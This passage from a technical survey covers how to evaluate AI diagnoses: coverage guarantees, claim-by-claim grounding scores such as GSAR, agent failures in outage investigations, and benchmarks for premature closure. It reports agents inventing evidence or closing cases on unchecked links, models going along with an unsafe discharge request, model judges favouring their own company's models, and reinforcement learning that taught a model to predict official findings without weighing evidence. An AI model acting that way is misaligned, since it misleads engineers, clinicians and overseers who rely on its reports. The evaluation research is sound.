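A higher target requires a lower cut-off or more cases. For 90%, the calculation gives the ninth value, so the set must include everything with a probability of at least 5%. For 95%, it gives 9.5, which rounds up to 10, but there is no tenth value, so the hospital would have to list every possible diagnosis or collect at least 19 cases.

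The guarantee doesn't limit the length of the list. A poor model can reach 80% coverage by naming so many diseases that the doctor learns little. The guarantee also applies only to diagnoses that the model lists. If the model never listed the cause of a past case, that cause's probability counts as 0%, and enough such cases lower the cut-off to zero. The set would then have to include everything, even causes that nobody has listed.

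The stated chance is an average over cases that resemble the calibration cases, not the chance for a particular patient. As with ECE, a good average can hide poor results for rare diseases. For example, a method meets a 90% target exactly if its sets contain the right diagnosis for 884 of 950 patients with common diseases but only 16 of 50 with rare ones.

A hospital can set separate cut-offs for groups it can identify in advance, such as children and adults, if it has enough past cases in each. It cannot do this for patients with rare diseases, because it cannot identify them before diagnosis. If the hospital's mix of patients changes, a new case is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking, and the guarantee no longer holds until the hospital has collected new calibration cases.

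## How to check each claim against the evidence

When a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the diagnoses it gives with 70% confidence are correct. But this doesn't show an engineer whether the report on tonight's outage rests on a measurement or a guess. Checking that requires comparing each claim in the report with the evidence. People can do this by hand, but for large numbers of reports, evaluators often use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output.

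### From a report to labelled claims

The check has four steps:

1. Split the report into single claims, each of which could be true or false on its own. "The server ran out of memory after last night's release, which caused the outage" contains three. The logs may establish the memory shortage and its timing without showing that it caused the outage.
2. Link each claim to the evidence for it, such as a log entry, a reading with a time or a line in a patient's notes. If there is no evidence, keep the claim in the list and leave its entry blank.
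3. Label each claim. It is supported if the evidence establishes it as worded, contradicted if the evidence conflicts with it, and unsupported if the evidence does neither. An unsupported claim may still be true.
4. Combine the labels into a decision to act on the report, rewrite it or investigate further.

*GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) applies these steps to reports that AI agents write about computer incidents. It adds a fourth label, "complementary", for an alternative explanation that doesn't conflict with anything else in the report. The table shows Kamelhar's example. The score described below uses the weights.

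| Claim | Label | Type of evidence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor use on a server reached 97% at 14:02 | Supported | Tool reading | 1.00 |
| Requests dropped at the same time | Supported | Specific data | 0.95 |
| The likely reason is a runaway background job | Unsupported | Inference | 0.60 |
| A regional network problem is also plausible | Complementary | Alternative finding | 0.85 |
| The overload was brief | Contradicted (a log shows it lasting through 14:17) | Inference | 0.60 |

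The claim about the background job is the diagnosis. The readings show that the server was overloaded, but nothing in the list identifies the cause.

### What a citation has to do

A program can check whether a cited item exists. This catches the crudest errors, such as the two invented items in the British rail case described earlier.

Deciding whether the item supports the claim takes more judgment, as the compression reading from Gorham showed. Even an accurate reading can be misleading. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that tested the connection to a service on the wrong port, the numbered channel on which a program listens. The connection failed, as it would have on a healthy system, but an agent could cite the failure as a symptom of the outage. A checker therefore has to look at how the agent obtained a reading as well as its value.

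A citation can exist and support its claim without mattering to the diagnosis. In Kamelhar's example, an engineer would have little reason to change the diagnosis if the drop in requests turned out to be false, but if the processor reading were false, there would be no overload to explain. For each claim, the checker can ask whether the diagnosis would still hold without it. An evidence-removal test checks this experimentally by removing the evidence and seeing whether the model changes its diagnosis.

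A diagnosis holds only if every claim it depends on is true, so the uncertainty in those claims compounds. If it depends on four claims, and each independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only 66%. Adding ten accurate but irrelevant readings to the report does not change that figure.

### The GSAR score

GSAR turns the labels into a number:

S = (G + K) / (G + U + ρX + K).

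G, U, X and K are the total weights of the supported, unsupported, contradicted and complementary claims. The factor ρ, which Kamelhar sets at 0.5, controls how much a contradicted claim lowers the score. A report that scores 0.80 or more passes. If it scores between 0.65 and 0.80, a model rewrites it from the same evidence. If it scores below 0.65, the agents collect more evidence. By default they can do this twice, after which the system releases the report with a warning.

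The five claims in the example score 2.80/3.70, or 0.76, so a model rewrites the report. Kamelhar recommends dropping or softening the unsupported and contradicted claims without running any more tools. Dropping both would raise the score to 1 but also remove the diagnosis. Without running more tools, the model can't get a list of the jobs running on the server, which might have confirmed or ruled out the runaway job.

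Simpler weights make the score's behaviour easier to see. In the next table, readings weigh 1, inferences weigh 0.4 and ρ is still 0.5.

| Claims in the report | Calculation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four supported readings, two unsupported inferences, one contradicted reading | 4 / (4 + 0.8 + 0.5) | 0.75 | Rewrite |
| The same report without the contradicted reading | 4 / (4 + 0.8) | 0.83 | Pass |
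| Nine supported readings, one unsupported inference | 9 / (9 + 0.4) | 0.96 | Pass |

The report passes if it leaves out the contradicted reading, although both inferences are as unsupported as before. Kamelhar included the penalty to stop reports from gaining by suppressing contradictions. The penalty stops a judge from discarding contradicted claims after labelling them, but it cannot count a claim that the report never makes. Deleting a false statement is often the right correction, but it can also hide the evidence that contradicted the statement, which may count against the diagnosis too. A checker should therefore also list the important findings in the file and ask whether the report accounts for each.

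The penalty is also oddly mild, since at ρ = 0.5 a refuted claim is penalized half as much as the same claim with no evidence either way. If the evidence had neither supported nor refuted the contradicted reading, the first report would have scored only 4/5.8, or 0.69. Kamelhar restricts ρ to values between 0 and 1, but the formula also works above 1. At ρ = 2, the first report scores 0.59 and the agents have to investigate further.

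The report with nine readings passes easily, even though its one unsupported inference may be the claim that names the root cause. Changing the weights does not solve this. With GSAR's default weight of 0.60 for inferences, the report scores 0.94. Kamelhar suggests that strictly regulated users lower this weight towards 0, so that only measurements count. At 0, the report would score 1, because an unsupported claim with zero weight does not lower the score.

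A report can have a high average score even when its diagnosis depends on an unsupported claim. To prevent this, the evaluator can fail any report that lacks support for the root cause or for any claim the root cause depends on, whatever its score. The score can then measure the quality of the rest of the report.

Kamelhar tested GSAR on FEVER, a public set of short factual claims paired with sentences from Wikipedia, not on incident reports. Four models, judging one claim at a time, labelled only 6% to 37% of the false claims as contradicted, depending on the model and the sample. They labelled some of the other false claims as unsupported, which at least lowers the score. The complementary label is more worrying because it raises the score. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, 100 of 200 claims passed, 82 of them only because GSAR gives credit for complementary claims. Kamelhar counts this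 as a gain, but Opus also used the label for 44% of the claims that FEVER's human annotators said the evidence could not settle.

In a harder test, Kamelhar told a model to write 200 summaries, each with at least one confident claim that went beyond the evidence. As judges, GPT-5.4 passed 135 of them and Opus 4.7 passed 24, so a cut-off of 0.80 means little until the evaluator adjusts it to the chosen judge. On a sample of 50 of these summaries, GSAR's scores with GPT-5.4 as the judge correlated at −0.24 with grades from Opus, so higher scores tended, if anything, to go with worse grades. On single claims, the correlation was +0.53. No people graded either sample.

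### Right diagnoses without the decisive check

Wang and colleagues measured how often agents name the right cause without collecting the evidence for it. They introduced 754 faults into two demonstration applications, an online shop and a train-ticket service, and recorded each failing system so that every agent could query the same data. For each fault, annotators listed the facts a complete diagnosis must establish, usually about three, and the tool outputs that could establish them. Agents could establish these facts in any valid way. The table gives the online shop results for three of the eleven models.

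| Model | Right diagnosis | Complete evidence | Right, but evidence incomplete | Wrong, but evidence complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 39% | 33.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 72% | 64% | 15.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42% | 55% | 9.2% | 21.7% |

Almost half of GPT-5's correct diagnoses lacked part of the evidence. On the train-ticket service, 29.4% of its answers were correct but had incomplete evidence. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, often collected all the evidence it needed but still drew the wrong conclusion.

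Three cases show what the agents left out:

- An agent correctly reported that the shop's shipping service was looking for programs with the wrong label. It saw the label that the service was looking for, "shipping_service", but never looked up the label that the program carried, "shippingservice".
- Another agent correctly blamed a wrong database port. It confirmed that nothing answered at port 34001, but did not look up the port that the database was using, which was 3306. A database that had crashed would have refused the connection too.
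- A third agent correctly attributed a slow product catalogue to a delay in the code. It had seen response times rise from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds, but it never opened the code, which contained an instruction to wait three seconds.

The agents chose from a given list of components and fault types, which makes it easier to be right on partial evidence. An engineer who has to repair the system still needs the missing facts, because knowing that a port is wrong does not reveal the right one.

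A strict list of required facts could be unfair to agents that reach the answer another way, so Wang and colleagues read 100 correct but incomplete investigations by three models. In 73, the agent stopped at an informative error message without tracing its source. In 22, it guessed while the evidence still allowed other causes. Only five used a valid route that the annotators had missed.

A diagnosis can reasonably rest on a message that nearly always has the same cause, since such a message can justify high confidence in that cause. The report should then say that the cause is probable and that nobody has inspected the suspected part, so that the reader knows which check is left.

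The software around a model also affects how much the model checks. With GLM-5.1 on the train-ticket service, a simple loop of reasoning and tool use collected complete evidence in 38% of cases and was right in 55%. The same model inside Codex, OpenAI's tool for coding agents, collected complete evidence in 81% and was right in 67%, using about 1.6 times as many tokens. OpenCode, a similar tool, used far more tokens than Codex on these cases but did worse on both measures.

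### How investigations go wrong

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 16 types of reasoning failure in root cause analysis. The researchers ran 48,000 simulated failure scenarios with six open models, but built the catalogue from 170 outputs and then had GPT-5 label 3,073 of the runs. The models were weak by current standards. The best one included the right fault and location in its three guesses in at most 36% of cases on one system and 9% on the other. The table groups the failures by where they show up.

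| Where the failure shows up | Types of failure |
|---|---|
| In one proposed cause | Invented evidence; misread measurements; blaming the component that shows the symptom; placing an effect before its cause; unsupported causal links; blaming one copy of a service without evidence specific to it; arbitrary choice of evidence; too little evidence |
| Over the whole investigation | Keeping a belief after evidence against it; treating imagined tool results as real; endless speculation; repetition without progress |
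| At either level | Fixing on one explanation too early; invalid inference; self-contradiction; arithmetic errors |

*LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis*, a University of Waterloo team's summary of its own work, lists invented evidence and too little evidence as the most common reasoning failures. Checking claims one at a time is well suited to finding both. But the failures most closely associated with wrong diagnoses were settling on one explanation too early, repetition, arbitrary choice of evidence and keeping a refuted belief. When one of these was present, a correct diagnosis was at least 45% less likely. Difficult cases may cause both the failures and the wrong diagnoses, so the association does not show how much fixing the failures would help.

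An evaluator who reads only the finished report can miss all four of these failures, because every claim in it may have support even if the agent ignored the evidence for another cause. To find them, the evaluator needs the record of the investigation, including each query, its result and what the agent did next.

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, studied such records for 5,000 investigations by nine agent frameworks, the software that organises a model's work. They traced how each of 500 faults had spread from service to service. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right source in 90% of cases. Even in those cases, its account of how the fault had spread scored only 0.67 on average, where 1 means that every link was right and none was missing. An engineer who relies on such an account may look for damage in the wrong services.

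The researchers then examined 154 wrong diagnoses, all from one framework, and found that the agents had never gathered the decisive evidence, had misread it or had overridden it with unsupported reasoning. Several of these failures could occur in one run. Qwen3.5-Plus more often left evidence out. In 68% of its wrong diagnoses and 54% of Sonnet's, the model claimed that a fault had passed between two services but had not tested that link. Sonnet more often misread the evidence. In 86% of its wrong diagnoses and 62% of Qwen's, the model misunderstood which side of a connection a measurement described, which can reverse cause and effect. Both models also took missing data as a sign of health, in 44% of Qwen's wrong diagnoses and 30% of Sonnet's. A crashed service may produce no error messages, so a checker should accept "no errors in the log" as support for "the service was healthy" only with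 evidence that the service was still writing to the log.

To test whether the catalogue was useful, Lu and colleagues built DiagGuard, which gives an agent an overview of the available data and prompts it to audit its own work before it starts and before it answers. Accuracy rose in all 14 combinations of model, framework and test set, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. On one of the test sets, the share of runs with an untested link between services fell from 57% to 45%, but misread measurements did not become less common. Reminders seem to make agents collect more evidence but not interpret it better. A checker should therefore reread the original measurements instead of relying on the agent's summary.

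### Sources in medical answers

A medical diagnosis needs support from both the patient's record and medical knowledge. For the earlier patient with a fever, a cough and a chest shadow, the record can show the three findings, and a textbook can show that together they suggest pneumonia. Neither establishes that this patient has pneumonia. Even if a model cites a real and relevant textbook for the diagnosis, the diagnosis is still an inference, and the checker should label it as one.

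*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2024) used an automated method, SourceCheckup, to check whether the sources cited by five leading models of the time supported their answers to 1,200 medical questions. It checked more than 40,000 pairs of a statement and a source. Depending on the model, the cited sources did not fully support about 50% to 90% of the answers.

Those figures count whole answers, and an answer fails if even one statement is unsupported. If an answer contains seven statements and each independently has a 90% chance of being supported, 52% of such answers will fail. The better results could therefore come from a model that supports nine statements in ten, which is a much smaller problem than "half of the answers are unsupported" suggests. Under the same assumption, if 90% of seven-statement answers fail, each statement has only about a 72% chance of being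 supported. Evaluators should report both the share of statements that are supported and the share of answers in which every statement is supported.

The models in that study date from early 2024 or before, so its figures don't measure how well current models cite sources. But the distinction it measured, between giving a source and giving one that supports the statement, applies to any model. Newer tools also check whether the evidence supports what a model says. MedRAGChecker, published in 2026, splits biomedical answers into single claims, estimates the support for each and weights the results by reliability. Kamelhar describes it as the closest relative of GSAR.

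None of these checks would have revealed the earlier patient's tumour. Checking claims can show that the evidence supports a diagnosis, but not that it supports other diagnoses less. To compare them, the checker has to ask which other causes would produce the same findings and whether any evidence rules them out.

### How well model judges agree with experts

In the SourceCheckup study, GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time about whether a source was relevant. That rate doesn't show which errors GPT-4 made. Suppose experts label 100 claims and find 80 supported and 20 unsupported. If a model agrees with them on 76 of the supported claims and 12 of the unsupported ones, agreement is 88%, but the model has wrongly accepted 8 of the 20 unsupported claims, or 40%.

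Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The judge in this example labels 84 claims as supported. If it assigned those labels at random, it would agree with the experts 0.80 × 0.84 + 0.20 × 0.16 = 70% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70), or about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

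Riddell and colleagues report a much higher kappa of 0.92 for GPT-5's labels in their study. It is based on 30 investigations that two of the authors reviewed, about 1% of those GPT-5 labelled. With 16 types of failure, a sample of 30 contains few examples of the rarer ones, so the kappa is weak evidence of how well GPT-5 recognises those.

Lu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to label the purpose of 92,501 database queries, and human reviewers accepted 96% of a sample of 1,000. The reviewers saw each label before judging it, which may have made them more likely to agree with it, as with doctors who see a model's diagnosis before forming their own. In a similar review of 180 failure labels, two reviewers made the same decision 97% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.53. Both accepted nearly every label, so they would have agreed about 94% of the time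 by chance. The 154 wrong diagnoses give stronger evidence that people can apply the categories consistently, because two authors assigned the failure types independently and chose identical sets in 93.5% of cases.

Agreement between model judges is weaker evidence than agreement with experts, since models can share blind spots. Judges can also appear to agree by accident. During Kamelhar's tests, a login problem switched four runs from the model judges to simple fixed rules, without any error message. The results would have looked like agreement between independent judges if Kamelhar had not inspected the individual labels.

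Before relying on a model judge, an evaluator should have experts label a sample of claims from real reports without seeing the judge's labels, then compare the two sets of labels. Kamelhar suggests 100 to 200 human-graded examples for setting GSAR's weights. The sample should include many root-cause claims, because mistakes about root causes do the most harm, and enough unsupported and contradicted claims to measure how many of each the judge catches. Kamelhar advises against using the same model to write and judge a report, since it would repeat its own mistakes. The evaluator should repeat the comparison whenever the provider updates the judge, because the new version may be stricter or more lenient with the same cut-off.

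## How to test whether the model stops when evidence is insufficient

Doctors call it premature closure when someone commits to a conclusion before having enough information. A model avoids this by abstaining when the evidence does not settle the diagnosis. Checking a finished report can reveal an unsupported conclusion, but not how often the model abstains when it should. Measuring that requires cases in which "not yet" is the right response. Researchers make these cases by deleting the right option from an exam question, leaving out context that the answer depends on, or removing the evidence behind a conclusion. In the third method, they compare the result with a control case that had the same amount of other evidence removed.

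### Removing the right option

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five models on 500 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams. They removed the correct option from half the questions, mixed these with the intact ones and told the models to abstain if no option was appropriate. When the correct option was missing, the models chose an answer 55% to 81% of the time. On AfriMed-QA, a similar set from African medical schools, the range was 53% to 82%.

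The researchers then added a safety prompt telling the model to abstain unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct, because "it is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess". The average rate of choosing an answer when none was right fell from about 70% to 48% on both sets.

A model that always abstained would do perfectly on the altered questions, so accuracy on the intact ones matters too. Four of the models lost only 1 percentage point of accuracy on the intact questions on average. Grok 3, which improved most on the altered questions, lost noticeably more.

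### Missing options and missing evidence

Suppose a question describes a patient with a fever, a cough, a chest shadow and a biopsy that shows a tumour, but the only options are pneumonia, tuberculosis and a blood clot. The evidence is complete, and the right response is "none of these". If the options include a tumour but the question leaves out the biopsy, the right response is "I can't tell yet". A model could do well on one question and badly on the other, because the first requires enough confidence in the tumour to reject every option, while the second requires recognising that the remaining findings fit several diseases.

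Some tests remove the correct answer option but leave the evidence intact. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) took 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". It left the text of the questions unchanged, so the information was still sufficient. A model that had worked out the answer could reasonably reject the new option as false, but the test would count its choice of another option as a hallucination.

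Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, either deletes the right answer and offers "None of the other answers is correct", or deletes the patient's description and offers "There is not enough information to answer this question". *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) includes a control that offers "None of the options is correct" alongside the right answer. A model that picks this option whether or not the right answer is present has not detected that anything is missing.

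An exam question that lacks the correct option most resembles a task where a system must choose from a fixed list of causes, like the rheumatology lists described earlier that sometimes lacked the right diagnosis. The MedQA result shows that models seldom reject a list without the right answer, but it does not measure how often they would diagnose a patient from an incomplete record.

### Leaving out context

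Handler and colleagues came closer to that situation with HealthBench, a set of health conversations for which physicians wrote the grading criteria. Of the 861 questions they used, 181 lacked context but gave no sign of danger, and 180 lacked context and might be urgent. The models closed prematurely on 73% to 96% of the low-risk questions and 5% to 36% of the urgent ones. In one low-risk case, a patient described recurrent hand tremors with no clear cause or context. Grok 3 listed possible causes in detail and gave interim advice before recommending follow-up care.

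The researchers suggest that models respond to signs of danger more readily than to missing context, but they used different criteria for low-risk and urgent questions. A model failed a low-risk question if it answered directly without seeking clarification, and an urgent one if it gave advice without sending the patient for suitable care. A reply that guessed at the cause and then recommended a hospital could pass the urgent test, so the gap in results does not show that models detect missing information better in emergencies.

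The table gives the share of premature answers with the ordinary prompt and the safety prompt. For HealthBench, the safety prompt instructed the model to recommend immediate care in a possible emergency and to express uncertainty when it lacked information.

| Model | MedQA, no right option: ordinary | MedQA: safety | HealthBench, all 861: ordinary | HealthBench: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 21% | 16% |
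| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 25% | 19% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 24% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 34% | 28% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 45% | 38% |

The HealthBench totals are lower partly because 250 of the questions contained enough context for a direct answer to count as correct. The models asked for clarification or urged further care on only 3.5% of these under either prompt, so the safety prompt did not make them needlessly cautious on these questions.

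The models did far worse on 191 questions that physicians had written to provoke unsafe answers. They closed prematurely on 59% to 91% of these questions, and on 51% to 82% with the safety prompt. Some of the questions test whether a model complies with an unsafe request more than whether it recognizes missing evidence. One described a 5-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and asked for notes discharging the child with antibiotics. Four of the five models went along with the plan, even though there was enough evidence to justify refusing.

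Automatically deleting context does not always make a question unanswerable. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations, then inspected 33 of the shortened messages. Fourteen were still answerable. Twenty-four broke off mid-word, which is an obvious clue that something is missing.

The grading was also unreliable. Of 28 answers to messages that did lack important clinical information, model judges flagged 21% on average for unjustified confidence, while three clinicians, including Afrasyab, flagged 50% by majority vote. The judges also tended to favour models from their own company. Handler and colleagues' main judge, GPT-5.4, was also one of the five models they tested. Their HealthBench rates may therefore be too low, and GPT-5.4's lead is uncertain.

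An expert can confirm that a case is unanswerable after evidence has been removed. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) removed images from brain scans that showed either a glioblastoma or a tumour that had spread from elsewhere. A neuroradiologist who did not know how many images were missing chose "unsure" for all 30 reduced scans in the check. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) compares complete and incomplete questions, each with and without an option to abstain. This separates the effect of the missing details from the effect of offering that option.

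The instructions also affect what a test measures. Handler's exam prompt told models to abstain whenever they were not highly confident, an instruction that applies to hard questions as well as unanswerable ones. The prompt in *ROUNDS* (2026) tells the model not to abstain merely because a case is difficult. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) lets the model diagnose, ask for more information or hand the case to a clinician. If the only options are "answer" and "abstain", an evaluator cannot distinguish a model that would order the right test from one that would stop without seeking more information.

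### Removing the grounds for a conclusion

The accident and defect cases described earlier come from Nautil, a dataset that Bi and colleagues built to test when models close a case. It has 731 cases: 140 reports from four transport and chemical-safety agencies, 142 US aviation accidents, 130 US vehicle-defect investigations, and 319 incidents on a company's servers. The median case has 115 items of evidence. The model starts with a short brief, about four of the items, and neutral titles for the rest. It can open up to 12 items per turn for up to 15 turns, and must finish by declaring the case closed or not closed.

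The server incidents have no official findings, so GPT-6 Sol labelled whether each should close. When it investigated them again under the test conditions, it closed only 5 of the 39 test incidents it had labelled as closed. The main results exclude the server incidents and are based on 64 test cases, 23 with an official cause and 41 without.

The first test measures whether the model closes the right cases. The source-only rule described earlier closes every case from the four agencies and leaves every US aviation and vehicle case open. The rule is correct for 18 of the 23 cases with a known cause (78.3%) and 36 of the 41 without one (87.8%), so its balanced accuracy is 83.0%. To remove this shortcut, Bi and colleagues also calculate balanced accuracy within each source and average the results. The rule gives the same answer to every case from a source, so it scores 50% on this measure.

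In the second test, the researchers took each case in which GPT-6 Sol had reached a conclusion and deleted the items its answer cited. As a control, they made another version of each case by deleting the same number of items that the answer did not cite. If the model stops reaching a conclusion in both versions, it may be reacting only to having less information. If it stops only when the cited items are missing, its decision depends on that evidence.

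The table shows both tests. Nautil-SFT and Nautil-RLVR are versions of Qwen3.5-9B that the researchers trained.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy within sources | Closed: other evidence removed | Closed: grounds removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 49.9% | 48.2% | 92.8% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.3% | 77.0% | 100% | 92.8% |
| Nautil-SFT | 69.2% | 60.4% | 52.2% | 26.1% |
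| Nautil-RLVR | 83.3% | 74.1% | 76.8% | 60.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 81.8% | 73.0% | 82.6% | 34.8% |
| Source-only rule | 83.0% | 50.0% | – | – |

Gemini still closed 93% of cases after the evidence that had settled them was removed, although its high accuracy suggests that it can tell settled cases from unsettled ones. Nautil-SFT's closure rate halved. The removal test covers only 23 cases, and on these alone the difference between the two models' drops could be due to chance. The test also favours GPT-6 Sol, because the removed evidence is what GPT-6 Sol happened to cite, and another model might have closed some of the cases on good evidence that remained.

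### Overstatement and the choice of judge

In the third test, a model judge compares the final answer with the official finding. It checks whether the cause is right, whether the answer overstates the evidence and, for open cases, whether the answer names what is missing. GPT-6 Sol was the main judge, and Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same answers as a check.

| Model | Right cause (GPT-6 Sol) | Overstated (GPT-6 Sol) | Overstated (Sonnet 5) | Right and not overstated (GPT-6 Sol) | Right and not overstated (Sonnet 5) |
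|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 54% | 97% | 81% | 3% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84% | 91% | 55% | 9% | 42% |
| Nautil-SFT | 56% | 35% | 11% | 43% | 63% |
| Nautil-RLVR | 62% | 38% | 20% | 36% | 50% |

Gemini named the right cause far more often than the trained models but usually claimed more than the file established. It closed 17 of the 41 undetermined cases, and GPT-6 Sol rated all 17 conclusions as overstated. It also overstated the evidence in cases it was right to close. In the British rail accident, it correctly named the trapped coat but restated hedged remarks about sunlight and a monitor's contrast as the established reason the driver missed the passenger.

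The measured rate of overstatement depends heavily on the judge. One judge found that Gemini overstated in 91% of its answers, while the other found 55%. In a separate sample of 50 answers, which included none from Gemini, GPT-6 Sol found overstatement in 70%, Grok 4.7 in 72% and Sonnet 5 in 28%. GPT-6 Sol and Sonnet 5 agreed on only half of these answers, barely better than chance (kappa 0.15). All three judges found much less overstatement in models trained on Nautil than in the others, so that comparison is fairly reliable.

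### Training a model to leave cases open

Bi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 545 worked investigations to create Nautil-SFT. GPT-6 Sol wrote the investigations with access to the official analysis, and a program rejected plans that cited evidence before opening it. The training barely changed how often the model found the cause, but it raised the share of causal claims based on evidence the model had read from 26% to 78%.

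Nautil-SFT's overstatement fell partly because it claimed less. According to GPT-6 Sol, 27% of its answers made no causal claim, and all of these were cases it left open. Nautil-SFT named the specific missing evidence in only 32% of its open cases, while Gemini did so in all of its own. Gemini left fewer cases open, but those cases would give an investigator more help.

The model learned to leave cases open by training on examples of open cases. When the researchers removed those examples from training, the model never left a case open, and 84% of its answers were overstated. The untrained model still tended to close cases when prompted to reason step by step or to keep a list of hypotheses.

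Further reinforcement learning produced Nautil-RLVR. The model received a reward of +1 when its decision whether to close matched the official finding and −1 when it did not, with small deductions for faults such as citing unread evidence. Balanced accuracy rose from 69.2% to 83.3%. But the model became less sensitive to the removal of supporting evidence, and the share of answers that discussed the main alternative explanation fell from 38% to 17%. Rewarding only the decision seems to have taught the model, in part, to predict the official finding without weighing the evidence for it.

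Rewarding the quality of the conclusion did not fix this. Bi and colleagues added a model judge's checklist score to the reward for every answer, and after ten training steps the model closed only 17% of the cases it should have closed. They suggest that the cause is how this type of training compares several attempts at the same case. If all eight attempts wrongly leave a case open, a reward for the decision alone scores them equally. With the checklist added, the best-written attempt scores highest, so the model learns to write more answers like it.

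The collapsed model overstated in only 19% of its answers and had the highest average checklist score of any version. A developer who looked only at the judge's scores could have chosen it. Counting the checklist score only when the decision was right prevented the collapse, but balanced accuracy rose only to 73.0%.

### Comparing rival explanations

JustDiag, the outage system described earlier, changes the procedure around the model instead of training it. A coordinating agent proposes two to four competing explanations and divides each into claims to check. Specialist agents query the measurements and mark each claim as supported, contradicted or undecided, with a confidence from 0 to 1. The system multiplies this confidence by 1.5 for a high-priority claim, 1 for a medium one and 0.75 for a low one. An explanation's score is the weighted total for its supported claims minus the weighted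 total for its contradicted claims. If a high-priority claim is supported with confidence 0.8 and a low-priority one is contradicted with confidence 0.8, the score is 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6.

The score ranks explanations but is not a probability, and it can grow simply because agents check the same claims again. JustDiag therefore uses other conditions to decide how an investigation ends. A case can end as "need more evidence" or "stalled", as described earlier, or in one of two other ways:

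- It is resolved if the leading explanation has strong support, the agents have checked enough of its claims, no important conflict remains and no evidence is missing that could separate it from its rivals.
- It is provisionally resolved if one explanation is clearly ahead but minor doubts remain.

In one incident, a flood of connections overwhelmed a server and slowed its disks. A version of the system without these procedures identified the disks as the cause and marked the case resolved. JustDiag scored the connection flood at 67 and the two other explanations at −6 and −15. Its leading explanation matched the engineers' account, but it marked the case as stalled because one finding conflicted with that explanation and one check was outstanding.

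Bi and colleagues compared the two versions on 66 real incidents, with GPT-5.4 grading the results against engineers' accounts.

| Measure | JustDiag | Same system without these procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome score (out of 100) | 57.7 | 51.0 |
| Process score (out of 100) | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Incidents resolved, fully or provisionally | 62 | 65 |
| Average time | 457 seconds | 316 seconds |
| Average tool calls | 33.7 | 23.5 |
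| Average tokens | 218,000 | 154,000 |

JustDiag's extra caution took over 40% more time, tool calls and tokens. The process score is weaker evidence of a benefit than the outcome score, because it rewards recording alternatives and conflicts, which JustDiag is built to do. Outcome scores varied by about 20 points from case to case. If the two sets of scores were independent, the 95% interval for the difference of 6.7 points would run from about −0.4 to 13.8. Both versions investigated the same incidents, so a paired comparison would probably give a narrower interval.

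The study does not show that competition between explanations caused the gain. In a test on ten incidents, removing the competition raised the outcome score slightly, from 53.6 to 55.8, while removing the checks on individual claims lowered it to 45.9. Ten incidents are too few to determine whether competition helps.

JustDiag can also close a case wrongly. In one incident that the researchers present as a clean resolution, it identified heavy disk writing as the cause, with every claim checked and no conflicts outstanding. According to the engineers, a burst of network traffic had exhausted the machine, and any disk activity was probably secondary. JustDiag had examined 20 of the 53 available measurements. Its conditions for closing a case apply only to the explanations it has generated and the evidence it has collected.

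### When finding nothing counts as evidence

Even if a service was still writing to its log, what the agent can conclude from finding no errors there depends on what it searched. To support the conclusion that no service reported an error, the agent needs every service's complete log for the outage. The first 20 search results are not enough, and neither is the complete log of one service.

In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) state that failing to find something justifies the answer "no" only if the evidence covers everything the question covers and is complete for everything it covers. Otherwise the answer is "unknown". They tested three small models on 2,500 pairs of synthetic examples on topics such as student records and drug warnings. The examples in each pair had the same question and facts and differed only in what the evidence covered.

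The table gives the errors with a plain prompt and with one that explained the rule and told the model to default to "unknown".

| Model | Plain prompt: wrong "no" | Plain prompt: wrong "unknown" | Cautious prompt: wrong "no" | Cautious prompt: wrong "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% | 21.6% | 13.0% | 30.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 11.8% | 12.1% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% | 0.9% | 31.0% | 6.8% |

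The cautious prompt reduced one error and increased the other in all three models. Stating what the evidence covered made a much larger difference. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the models got both members of a pair right 95% to 100% of the time when the text stated whether the record was complete. When they had to infer this from the type of source, they got both right only 6% to 15% of the time, mostly because they treated partial records as complete. A tool that searches logs or patient notes should therefore report which records and period it covered, even when it finds nothing.

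Models can also make the opposite mistake, asking for more information even when they are told that a record is complete. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) describes a service that may go live only if it has passed its tests and has approval. The record shows that it passed the tests but doesn't mention approval. The model should refuse if the record of approvals is complete and ask for more information if it isn't. Across 960 such problems, five of the six models asked for more information in 21% to 46% of the cases where a complete record justified a refusal. Llama 4 Maverick never did, which suggests that the problems were clear enough to solve.

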